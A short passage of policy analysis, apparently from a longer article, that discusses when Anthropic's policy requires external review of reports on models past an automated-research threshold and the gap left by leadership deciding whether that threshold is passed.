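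An explanation of how the models work would not settle this dispute, which is about how much faster a company's research is going than it otherwise would. Outsiders can take part only if they see the company's data. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's own leadership judges whether a model has passed the threshold, although the trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. If leadership wrongly decides that a model has not passed it, the outside review most likely to catch the error might not be required.
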